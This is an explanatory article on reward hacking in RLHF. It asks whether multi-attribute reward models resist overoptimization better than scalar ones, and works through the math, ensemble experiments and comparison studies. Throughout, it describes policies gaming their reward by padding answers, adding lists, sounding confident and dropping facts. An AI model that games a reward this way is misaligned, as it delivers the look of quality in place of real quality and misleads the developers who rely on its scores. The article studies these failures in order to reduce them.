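# Do multi-attribute reward models resist reward hacking better than scalar ones?

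## How reward models score answers and how training games them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. People first compare or rate a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. A language model, called the policy, then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

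A reward model's scores are predictions of human judgement, and some of them are wrong. If it rates long, confident answers slightly too high, training on its scores will make the policy wordier and more confident, whether or not the answers get better. This is called reward hacking. The score rises because of the reward model's errors or omissions, while the quality it is meant to measure does not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may well score better on new questions too, because the problem is in what the score measures.

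Most reward models are scalar: they give an answer one overall score. A multi-attribute reward model gives it several, one for each named quality (correctness, completeness, conciseness and so on), and a formula combines them into the number used for training. This is meant to make reward hacking harder, because a policy would have to inflate several scores at once. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a policy trained this way has to balance the qualities, because it can't get the best total by pursuing helpfulness and neglecting verbosity.

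### One answer, scored two ways

Suppose a patient taking lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. A doctor reads two answers and picks the shorter one. In four sentences, it warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and that the two drugs together can strain the kidneys, and it suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. The other answer runs to a full page, with headings, a list of back stretches and a confident assurance that the combination is fine.

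That pick is all that a scalar reward model usually has to learn from. Developers take an ordinary language model and add a head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal features into one number. They then train it with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is written as e raised to a score, that share depends only on the difference between the scores:

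P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

loss = −ln σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

In this formula, x is the question, a is the answer the doctor chose, b is the one she rejected, and r(x, a) and r(x, b) are the reward model's scores for them. The natural logarithm is written ln, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the short answer scores 2.0 and the long one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted chance that the doctor prefers the short one is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the chance would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all the pairs.

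Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. The data also shows which answer the doctor picked but not why. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, length will help predict the picks, and the reward model can learn to reward it.

Training an attribute score takes a different kind of label. The doctor now rates a single answer on each quality, say from 1 to 5, and the reward model learns to reproduce the ratings. The loss that Zhang and colleagues use is the squared error:

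loss = Σₖ ( sₖ(x, y) − tₖ )²

Here y is the answer, k runs over the K attributes, sₖ(x, y) is the model's score for attribute k, and tₖ is the doctor's rating for it. Training again minimises the average loss, now over all rated answers. If the doctor rates the short answer 5 for correctness, 3 for completeness and 5 for conciseness, and the model predicts 4.5, 3.5 and 5, the loss is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0, or 0.5. In Zhang and colleagues' design, each attribute has its own linear head, and all the heads use the same internal features. They also point out that good ratings on several qualities are much harder to collect than simple picks, so multi-attribute models often score answers less accurately than scalar ones.

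A developer can also get attribute scores by prompting a language model to judge each quality in turn, instead of using trained heads. Rubrics, now common in training, do this with a weighted list of criteria that a model marks as met or not met.

Whatever their source, the usual way to turn attribute scores into a reward is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + w_K s_K(x, y)

The weights w₁ to w_K set how much each quality counts. Zhang and colleagues weight the qualities equally in one version of their model by taking the plain average. The table applies weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to invented scores for the ibuprofen answers.

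| Answer | Correctness (0.5) | Completeness (0.3) | Conciseness (0.2) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Long and wrong, scored accurately | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Long and wrong, with a confident tone that fools the correctness score | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |

A fixed weighted sum still reduces the attribute scores to one number, so an error in one attribute score is enough to give the dangerous answer the same total as the safe one.

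### Two ways of optimising against a score

The simpler way is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The developer samples n answers to the same question from the policy, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 the patient gets an ordinary answer, and with n = 256 the patient gets the highest-scoring of 256 answers, so a larger n means stronger optimisation.

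Researchers measure how hard with the KL divergence, which compares the new distribution of answers with the starting model's. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more likely each has become. A KL of zero means that nothing has changed. For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

which gives about 1.84 at n = 16, 4.55 at n = 256 and 5.01 at n = 405. The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithm is natural. The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let u be the fraction of the starting model's possible answers that a given answer outscores. For one random sample, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so high values of u have become more likely. The KL is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u, and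 under this density the average of ln u is −1/n.

The derivation assumes that no two samples are identical. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound, although many earlier papers treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true KL never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. Mroueh (2024) gives the same expression as a bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The formula is close for page-long medical answers, which hardly ever repeat word for word, but it can be badly off for yes-or-no answers.

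Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO compares each answer's reward with the prediction of a second learned model, called a value function, and clips its updates to limit how far each step moves the policy. GRPO drops the value function and instead compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, making those above the group's average more likely.

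Because nothing in that loop stops the policy from drifting into strange text, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

training reward = R(x, y) − λ · KL(policy, starting model)

The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes drift. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind, used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

### Watching the score with a second score

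The training score rises whether or not the model is reward hacking, so detecting hacking requires a more trusted judgement that isn't used in training. Asking doctors to grade thousands of answers at every stage would cost far too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human graders, an approach most later experiments have copied.

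Their large model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against one of the small models, by best-of-n or by PPO, and tracked both a proxy score and a reference (or "gold") score. The proxy score came from the small model and was the one being maximised. The reference score came from the large model and served only as a check.

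The proxy score kept climbing. The reference score climbed with it at first, then flattened and fell. The stage at which more proxy score goes with less reference score is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL, the reference score followed these curves:

best-of-n: reference score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: reference score = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α is how fast the reference score rises at the start, and β is how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using data up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10, and the formula still fit. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their errors reduced the reference score less.

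One of their sample questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", with a reference score of 0.48. At n = 100, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the reference score dropped to −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the reference model rated at 0.55. Scores on single questions are noisy like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

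For the reference score to fall rather than level off, the proxy's errors must grow as answers move away from those in the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons that the longer answer always won, which goes on rewarding length far past the point where it helps. If the proxy were instead the reference score plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select answers whose noise happened to be high. But if the reference score and the noise varied equally and followed bell curves, half of the apparent gain would be real, so the reference score would still rise.

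Their results also suggest that PPO and best-of-n shouldn't be compared at the same KL. PPO used far more KL, both to reach its peak reference score and to fall from it, so a KL of 5 reflects a different amount of optimization in each. The KL penalty worked like early stopping. Training settled at a lower KL, but the reference score at any given KL was no better. The researchers cautioned that this might depend on their settings, and Lambert disagrees with the finding, writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. A more fundamental limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that their reference is a model, and the experiment doesn't test whether that model agrees with what people want.

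Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, reran the experiment with newer models, a KL penalty and the average of two reference models, which they checked against separate language-model judges. This time the reference score levelled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Yet between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in the reference score, so someone watching only for a fall would have missed the problem. In one pairing of policy and reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain by the end of reinforcement learning, but none of it under best-of-n, which can only choose among answers that the starting model already writes.

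The fall can also come very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO whose proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between training steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 0.50 to 0.33. The KL was still below 0.01. The sample is small, and the drop amounts to 14 fewer right answers, but the finished model also did worse on a larger set of 320 questions. A KL that is safe in one experiment may therefore not be safe in another. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

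How far optimisation can safely go depends partly on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reference model. The best reference score the proxies could reach grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, as 500 times the data raises that square root by only about 40%. Even so, a multi-attribute model could outperform a scalar one just because it was trained on more labelled answers.

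### Three meanings of "resists better"

The claim that one reward model resists hacking better than another may mean that the reference score starts to fall later, in which case the measure to compare is the KL at which that score peaks. A test has to run past the peak to find it. A best-of-n experiment that stops at n = 405, for example, cannot detect a fall that starts at a KL of 7. A late peak matters most to a developer who has no reference score to watch during training and might train past the peak.

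A second meaning is that the proxy score exceeds the reference score by less at equal KL. This comparison is only valid if both scores are in the same units. Halving every proxy score shrinks the gap, although best-of-n still picks the same answers. Gao and colleagues recalibrated their proxies for this reason, and Wang and colleagues put all their scores on the scale of one common set of answers. Units matter especially for split scores, because an average of 1-to-5 ratings and a Bradley–Terry score have no natural common scale.

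The claim can also mean that the reference score reaches a higher peak. That peak matters most to a developer who can check the reference score and stop training there.

A reward model can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. For example, on the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues, made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 give a reference score that peaks at 1.0, at a KL of 4. Values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 give a peak of 0.9, at a KL of 9. With the second reward model, the reference score keeps rising until the KL is more than twice as large, but the best answers it selects are worse.

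## What splitting the score can and cannot change

Zhang and colleagues argue that a split score makes a policy balance the qualities. Their argument assumes that a trick that raises the score for one quality lowers the score for another. For example, padding an answer may raise its completeness score but should lower its conciseness score.

A weighted sum doesn't guarantee that balance. With the weights from the ibuprofen example (0.5 for correctness, 0.3 for completeness, 0.2 for conciseness), an answer that gains two points of completeness and loses one point of correctness scores higher overall, because it gains 0.6 and loses 0.5, so training will favour it.

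Training can neglect an attribute even when it has a large weight. Under GRPO, a score that hardly varies among the answers to a question has little effect on how their totals compare. If two equally weighted scores vary independently, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.1, the first supplies 99% of the variance in the total. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports this behaviour in a translation task, where GRPO raised the readability score and ignored whether the translation was consistent with the original. To correct this, it rescales the scores so that each contributes equally.

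Rescaling may not be enough. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses a policy that chooses between answers that favour a primary score, such as correctness, and answers that favour an easier secondary one. If the rule for combining the scores is symmetric, meaning that swapping them leaves the reward unchanged, training reinforces the easier kind of answer faster. That lead grows because the policy learns from its own samples. With both GRPO and its rescaled variant, the policy became more likely to give primary-favouring answers at first, then moved to the easier kind. The setting is much simpler than real chatbot training, but the result is a clear counterexample to the idea that using several scores forces a model to improve on all of them.

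### Why several linear heads equal one

In many multi-attribute models, the attribute scores come from linear heads on shared features. Let f(x, y) be the list of numbers that the shared network computes for an answer, and let vₖ be the list of coefficients in head k. The head multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results, written vₖ · f(x, y). With fixed weights wₖ, the combined score is

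R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ (vₖ · f(x, y)) = (Σₖ wₖvₖ) · f(x, y)

The sum in the last bracket is a fixed list of coefficients, one for each feature, so it is an ordinary scalar head. Any constant terms in the heads add up to one constant, which makes no difference. So for every multi-attribute model of this kind, a scalar model on the same features can give each answer the same reward as the multi-attribute model does. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning would produce the same results with either model.

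The table shows this for a made-up model with just two features, one that rises with factual accuracy and one that rises with length.

| Head | Weight | Accuracy coefficient | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Conciseness | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Equivalent single head | – | 0.56 | 0.24 |

An answer with an accuracy feature of 2 and a length feature of 3 gets attribute scores of 2.6, 3.4 and −2.4. Their weighted sum is 1.84, the same score the single head gives. The conciseness head penalises length heavily, but the combined score still rises by 0.24 for each unit of length. With the other weights unchanged, the conciseness weight would have to exceed 0.5 before extra length stopped raising the score.

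Training the heads separately makes no difference by itself. If the features are fixed, every answer has a rating for every attribute, and the loss is squared error, then averaging the trained heads gives the same head as training one head on the averaged ratings, because the least-squares solution is linear in the ratings.

A split score built this way can therefore resist reward hacking better than a scalar score in only four ways. One is that attribute labels may improve the shared features. Training only on a doctor's picks might produce features that mix length with correctness, and training on separate ratings could separate the two. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason for training scalar and attribute heads together.

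Splitting the score can also leave fewer numbers to fit to the preference data. A scalar head on 2,000 features has 2,000 coefficients, and some of them can pick up accidental patterns in that data, such as the length of the preferred answers. Once a developer has trained and frozen three attribute heads, only three weights remain to fit. Three weights are less able to pick up accidental patterns, but also less able to capture any real quality that the heads miss. The heads themselves still learn from ratings, which may contain the same biases as the preference data.

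The developer can instead replace the sum with a rule that no single linear head can reproduce, such as taking the lowest attribute score. A single linear head also can't reproduce a sum whose weights change with the question, although for any one question the reward is still a single linear head.

The remaining way splitting the score can help is by informing developers. If they record the separate scores, they can see which attribute rose, which they can't tell from the total, and step in.

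This derivation doesn't cover scores from separate models or separately prompted judges, because those scores don't come from one shared layer. Training still uses one number, but averaging separate scores can make that number more accurate by cancelling some of their errors.

### When averaging cancels errors

An error here is the difference between a score and the quality that it should measure, with all scores on a common scale. Suppose K scores each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two scores have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the summed errors is made up of K variances of σ² and K(K−1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², so

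variance of the mean error = σ²(1 + (K−1)ρ)/K

With five scores, the variance is 0.20σ² if the errors are independent, 0.36σ² at ρ = 0.2, and 0.92σ² at ρ = 0.9. Adding more scores lowers the variance toward ρσ² as K increases, but never below it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated the errors of real judges are. Nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which by the formula above makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

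All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli's judges all answered the same question, whereas attribute judges answer different ones, so their errors might be less correlated. This depends on whether the same trick can raise several attribute scores. For example, a confident tone that makes an answer look both more correct and more complete would cause errors in both scores.

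Selection makes shared errors matter more than the variance alone suggests. Each score's error can be split into a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that score. At ρ = 0.2, the shared part makes up 20% of the error variance in a single score. Averaging five scores shrinks the specific parts but not the shared part, which then makes up 56% of the error variance in the mean score. At ρ = 0.9, it makes up 98% of the variance in the mean. If the errors are normally distributed, the shared part also accounts, on average, for the same 56% and 98% of the error in answers that win because the mean score overrates them.

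Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound the damage for best-of-n. If V is the variance of the mean error, and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve of that variance, the average amount by which the scores overrate the selected answer is at most

√(2V ln n)

plus any constant error that applies equally to every answer to the question. The constant doesn't affect which answer wins. For n = 256, the bound is 3.3σ with one score. With five scores it is 2.0σ at ρ = 0.2 and 3.2σ at ρ = 0.9.

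They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If an answer's true quality were one point lower than supposed, and every judge overrated it by one point more, the scores and the disagreement between them would stay the same. Five judges who agree may therefore all be right or all share the same error, and only an outside check can tell which.

A correlation that holds for ordinary answers may also fail once training begins. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied proxies that track the true reward under a starting policy. In its traffic simulator, average speed was a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drove roughly as people do. When reinforcement learning maximised average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the starting policy. The paper found the same pattern in pandemic control, blood glucose regulation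 and RLHF. A low ρ measured on the starting model's answers is therefore weak evidence that the errors will stay independent under optimisation.

### What ensembles of scalar models achieved

The experiments closest to this argument use ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, each trained to estimate overall quality. They therefore test whether combining scores cancels errors, but not whether attribute labels help.

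*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) adapted the experiment by Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided both the training labels and the reference score. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble contained five proxies that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring head and the order of the training data. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

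They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for variance between members. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL of about 8.4. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles raised the final reference score over the average single model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization in either case. The plain mean overoptimized with noisy labels, because one member that badly overrates an answer can still pull up the average.

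Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it, with no notable loss in the reference score. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, with a considerable loss in the final reference score. The ensembles kept an advantage with larger reward models or more training data.

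These results are encouraging, but the labels came from the same model that served as the reference. They included random flips but no systematic bias, such as the preference for long answers that human annotators might have. Ensemble members trained on human labels could all learn that preference.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human preferences for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions helpfully. For a third task, writing factually accurate news summaries, they used labels of whether one text supported another. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then turned each into a reward model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

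On ordinary test data, these models were almost equally accurate. For the Reddit task, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But on optimised answers, two reward models built from different starting models gave the top score to different answers out of 16 candidates more than half the time. Reward models built from the same starting model also scored one another's top answers too highly, which suggests they shared errors from their original training.

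The researchers therefore compared two kinds of five-member ensemble, one with five different starting models and one with a single starting model. With best-of-n on the Reddit task, a larger reference model preferred the selected summary to an ordinary one from the policy at these rates:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with one starting model | 87.3% |
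| Ensemble with five starting models | 90% |

Reinforcement learning moved the policy further and exposed more reward hacking. The reference score fell most often with single reward models. It fell least often with ensembles built from five starting models, and then only when the members were the smallest size. But the reference model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Judging the answers with a separate model, PaLM 2, revealed more reward hacking than the reference score had shown.

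Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies had learned from the ensembles with five different starting models. On the helpfulness task, about 50% of the policies' answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. The preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but training greatly exaggerated that difference. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which made the summaries harder to fault but less informative. All the ensemble members rewarded these habits, so averaging their scores couldn't remove them.

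The variance formula predicts this limit, which applies directly to attribute scores. Five scores give little protection against reward hacking if they all reward list formatting, even if they are named for different qualities.

Later work supports this. In its review of the field, *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that save compute by putting several linear heads on one shared network, which is also the usual layout of a multi-attribute model. It reports that ensembles built with LoRA, a method that trains small additions inside the network, resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. Members that differ only in their last layer share the same features, including any faults in them.

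Afrin and Shihab also ran a small test in which five judges selected among 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The five-judge average overrated its selected answers less than single judges did, and it picked correct answers more often, by 2.8 percentage points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It did not reliably pick better than the best single judge, and none of the more elaborate weightings clearly beat it. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models. Still, it shows that combining scores can reduce overrating without greatly improving which answers are selected.

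### Qualities missing from the list

Even perfectly accurate attribute scores can mislead if they leave out an attribute that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about several attributes and an optimiser whose reward counts only some of them. In their model, more of any attribute is better, but resources are limited and each attribute has a lowest possible value. They proved that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value.

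When the optimiser reaches its best state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources, and using them to increase a counted attribute would raise the reward.

For example, let a, b and c be the amounts of a fixed budget, such as the space in an answer, that go to three qualities, with a + b + c = 9. The true value is √a + √b + √c, so each extra unit of a quality adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only a and b.

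| Budget (a, b, c) | Proxy √a + √b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7) | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.24 | 4.24 |

Optimising the proxy from (1, 1, 7) helps at first, because a and b were short of resources. The true value peaks at (3, 3, 3). Moving on to (4.5, 4.5, 0) raises the proxy from 3.46 to 4.24 but lowers the true value from 5.20 to 4.24, below its starting value. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with an inaccurate proxy, but here both attribute scores are exactly right.

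Omitting an attribute does only limited damage when that attribute can't fall far. In this example, the loss can't get any worse because c can't fall below zero. A further theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing any attribute to an extreme makes the state either infeasible or undesirable.

Splitting a score into attributes can leave out a quality that a single score would reflect. When a doctor picks the better of two whole answers, her choice can reflect anything she noticed, including a warning about when to seek urgent help. A scalar model trained on her picks may learn to reward that warning, although perhaps too little. A list of correctness, completeness and conciseness may not count it at all. However, the theorem assumes that every attribute uses up resources, so an omitted quality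 is safer if improving a listed one also improves it without using more resources.

Leaving attributes out of the score usually doesn't rule out reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. If a policy can produce any mixture of behaviours, this holds only in trivial cases, such as when the proxy is constant or a rescaled copy of the true reward. The reason is again linearity, since a policy's expected reward is an average over its answers, weighted by how often each appears. Outside the trivial cases, some change in those frequencies will raise the proxy and lower the true reward, though training won't necessarily find it.

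Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the list of rewarded attributes as optimisation proceeds. They prove that small steps are safe if the reward counts the attributes that currently add the most true value per unit of resource, and if the optimiser doesn't waste resources. At (1, 1, 7), true value rises at a rate of 0.50 per unit of a or b but only 0.19 per unit of c, so counting a and b is the right choice. At (3, 3, 3), the three rates are equal and the guarantee no longer holds, so the developer has to stop or choose a new list. The scores for a and b keep rising past that point, so the developer needs fresh judgements of the whole answer to detect it.

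## Experiments that compare split and single scores directly

A direct experiment would optimise one policy against a scalar reward model and another against a multi-attribute one, then compare the two policies' reference scores. The result is evidence about the effect of splitting the score only if the reward models have no other differences that affect reward hacking.

Both reward models should start from the same base model. Gao and colleagues found that errors in larger reward models reduced the reference score less, so a large attribute model could beat a small scalar one just because it is larger.

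The split and single-score models should also learn from the same answers, with labels from the same source. This is hard because five ratings contain more information than a pick between two answers, and the ratings may come from careful human annotators while the picks come from a language model. One solution is to derive the picks from the ratings by treating the answer with the higher average rating as the preferred one.

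Researchers should compare the policies at equal KL, and continue training until at least one reference score falls. Training both policies for the same number of steps isn't enough, since one reward model may push its policy further than the other.

The reference score should be independent of both reward models being compared. A reference model trained on the same data as one of them is likely to share some of its errors, so an answer that exploits those errors will look like a real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues encountered this problem when they used a separate judge and found reward hacking that their reference score had not detected.

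Two experiments come close to this design, and each departs from it in ways that limit what its results prove.

### Fourteen prompted scores against one trained score

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, built their split score by prompting a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 qualities, with a separate prompt for each. The qualities included helpfulness, factual accuracy, relevance, readability, sufficient detail, bias, repetition and attention to the user's context. For faults such as "too long", a 10 meant the fault was absent. The answer's length was a fourteenth score.

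The researchers rescaled each score to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted which answer people preferred:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( λ₁[s₁(x, a) − s₁(x, b)] + … + λ₁₄[s₁₄(x, a) − s₁₄(x, b)] )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum as the score, so the split and scalar models were trained on the same kind of label with essentially the same loss. But training the scalar model adjusted a new head and all of Flan-T5-XL, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. Training the split model adjusted only the 14 weights, λ₁ to λ₁₄, and left the language model that produced the ratings unchanged.

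Go and colleagues tried two raters, Flan-T5-XL and the more capable GPT-3.5. The split and single scores share a base model only in the Flan-T5-XL version. The researchers drew 20,000 examples from each of two public collections of human preferences, HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant) and SHP (replies to Reddit posts).

To test for overoptimization, they followed Gao and colleagues and used a reference model to label the training pairs. For each collection, this was a scalar reward model that others had trained on a larger dataset. A smaller language model, Flan-T5-Large, then generated 256 answers to each of 100 new prompts, and each proxy selected the highest-scoring of n answers. The largest n was 256, which gives a KL of 4.55. The GPT-3.5 version stopped at n = 16, a KL of 1.84, because of the compute required.

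The gap between proxy and reference scores widened with n for every reward model, but it was smaller for the split ones and began at a larger n. The researchers also calculated the rank correlation between the average proxy and reference scores across values of n. It equals 1 if the reference score rises every time the proxy score does, and it doesn't depend on the units of either score.

In a separate test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers. Claude 2, a language model that had played no part in the scoring, then compared that pick with a random one of the 16. The win rate is how often Claude 2 preferred the reward model's pick.

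| Reward used for selection | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Split, rated by Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Scalar, trained from Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The rank correlation between proxy and reference scores is clearly higher for the split score. On the Reddit data, the scalar model's reference score had almost no tendency to rise with its proxy score. The GPT-3.5 correlations are the highest, but they cover only the easy early range up to n = 16, so the fair comparison is between the two rows based on Flan-T5-XL.

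The win rates are less consistent. On HH-RLHF the split score based on Flan-T5-XL led by 15.4 percentage points, more than three times the standard error of the difference (about 4.5 points, if the two rates are independent). On SHP its lead of 1.6 points is not evidence of a difference, because the standard error is nearly 6 points. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single run and have no error estimate.

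Claude 2 was also not a fully independent judge. It was instructed to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, all of which appear in the split model's list. It may therefore have favoured answers selected using a similar list, even though it is a different model.

In the same win-rate test, the reference models won 82.9% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 61.9% on SHP. So on HH-RLHF, a scalar model with more training data did at least as well as either split model, which suggests that too little data was a large part of the small scalar model's problem.

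### Attributes, few weights or a better judge

Go and colleagues suggest that having few weights protects the split score from accidental patterns in the preference data. To test this, they trained two copies of each kind of reward model on separate halves of the data, used the first copy to select answers, and checked whether the second copy's scores agreed with the first's. The split models' scores stayed close even at n = 256, while the scalar models' scores diverged. When they varied the amount of training data from 100 to 10,000 examples, the split pairs became consistent above about 500, but the scalar pairs remained much less consistent.

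This is good evidence that 14 weights depend less on the particular sample than 3 billion parameters do, but weaker evidence about reward hacking. Both copies of the split model used the same language model's ratings, so both would have equally overrated any answer that the language model overrated.

Training only a few weights isn't enough to make a reward model good, either. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a scalar classifier chose the better answer on familiar data 63.8% of the time when only its head was trained, and 72.1% when the whole model was trained.

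Go and colleagues report the most informative result in an appendix. Using the Flan-T5-XL rater on HH-RLHF, they varied the number of prompted scores, always keeping helpfulness and adding the others in order of importance.

| Number of scores | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (helpfulness only) | 70.7% | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 71.5% | 2.4 points |
| 6 | 75.4% | 3.8 points |
| 10 | 73.5% | 3.7 points |
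| 14 | 74.2% | 3.4 points |

A single prompted score for helpfulness beat the trained scalar model by 11.9 points, about three quarters of the split score's lead. The preference data hardly affect which answer it selects, because best-of-n picks the same answer whatever positive weight a single score has. Adding the other 13 scores raised the lead by 3.5 points, less than the standard error of that difference.

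So most of the difference in win rate on HH-RLHF came from prompting a general language model for ratings instead of training a reward model on a small dataset. Go and colleagues likewise suspect that their preference dataset was too small for the scalar model, while a prompted model can draw on what it learned in its original training. Their test of different raters fits this explanation, since the win rate rose steadily as they replaced an 80-million-parameter rater with larger ones, up to 3 billion parameters. The wording of the prompts mattered less. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the descriptions of all the qualities, the win rate was 71.7%, within the margin of error of the original.

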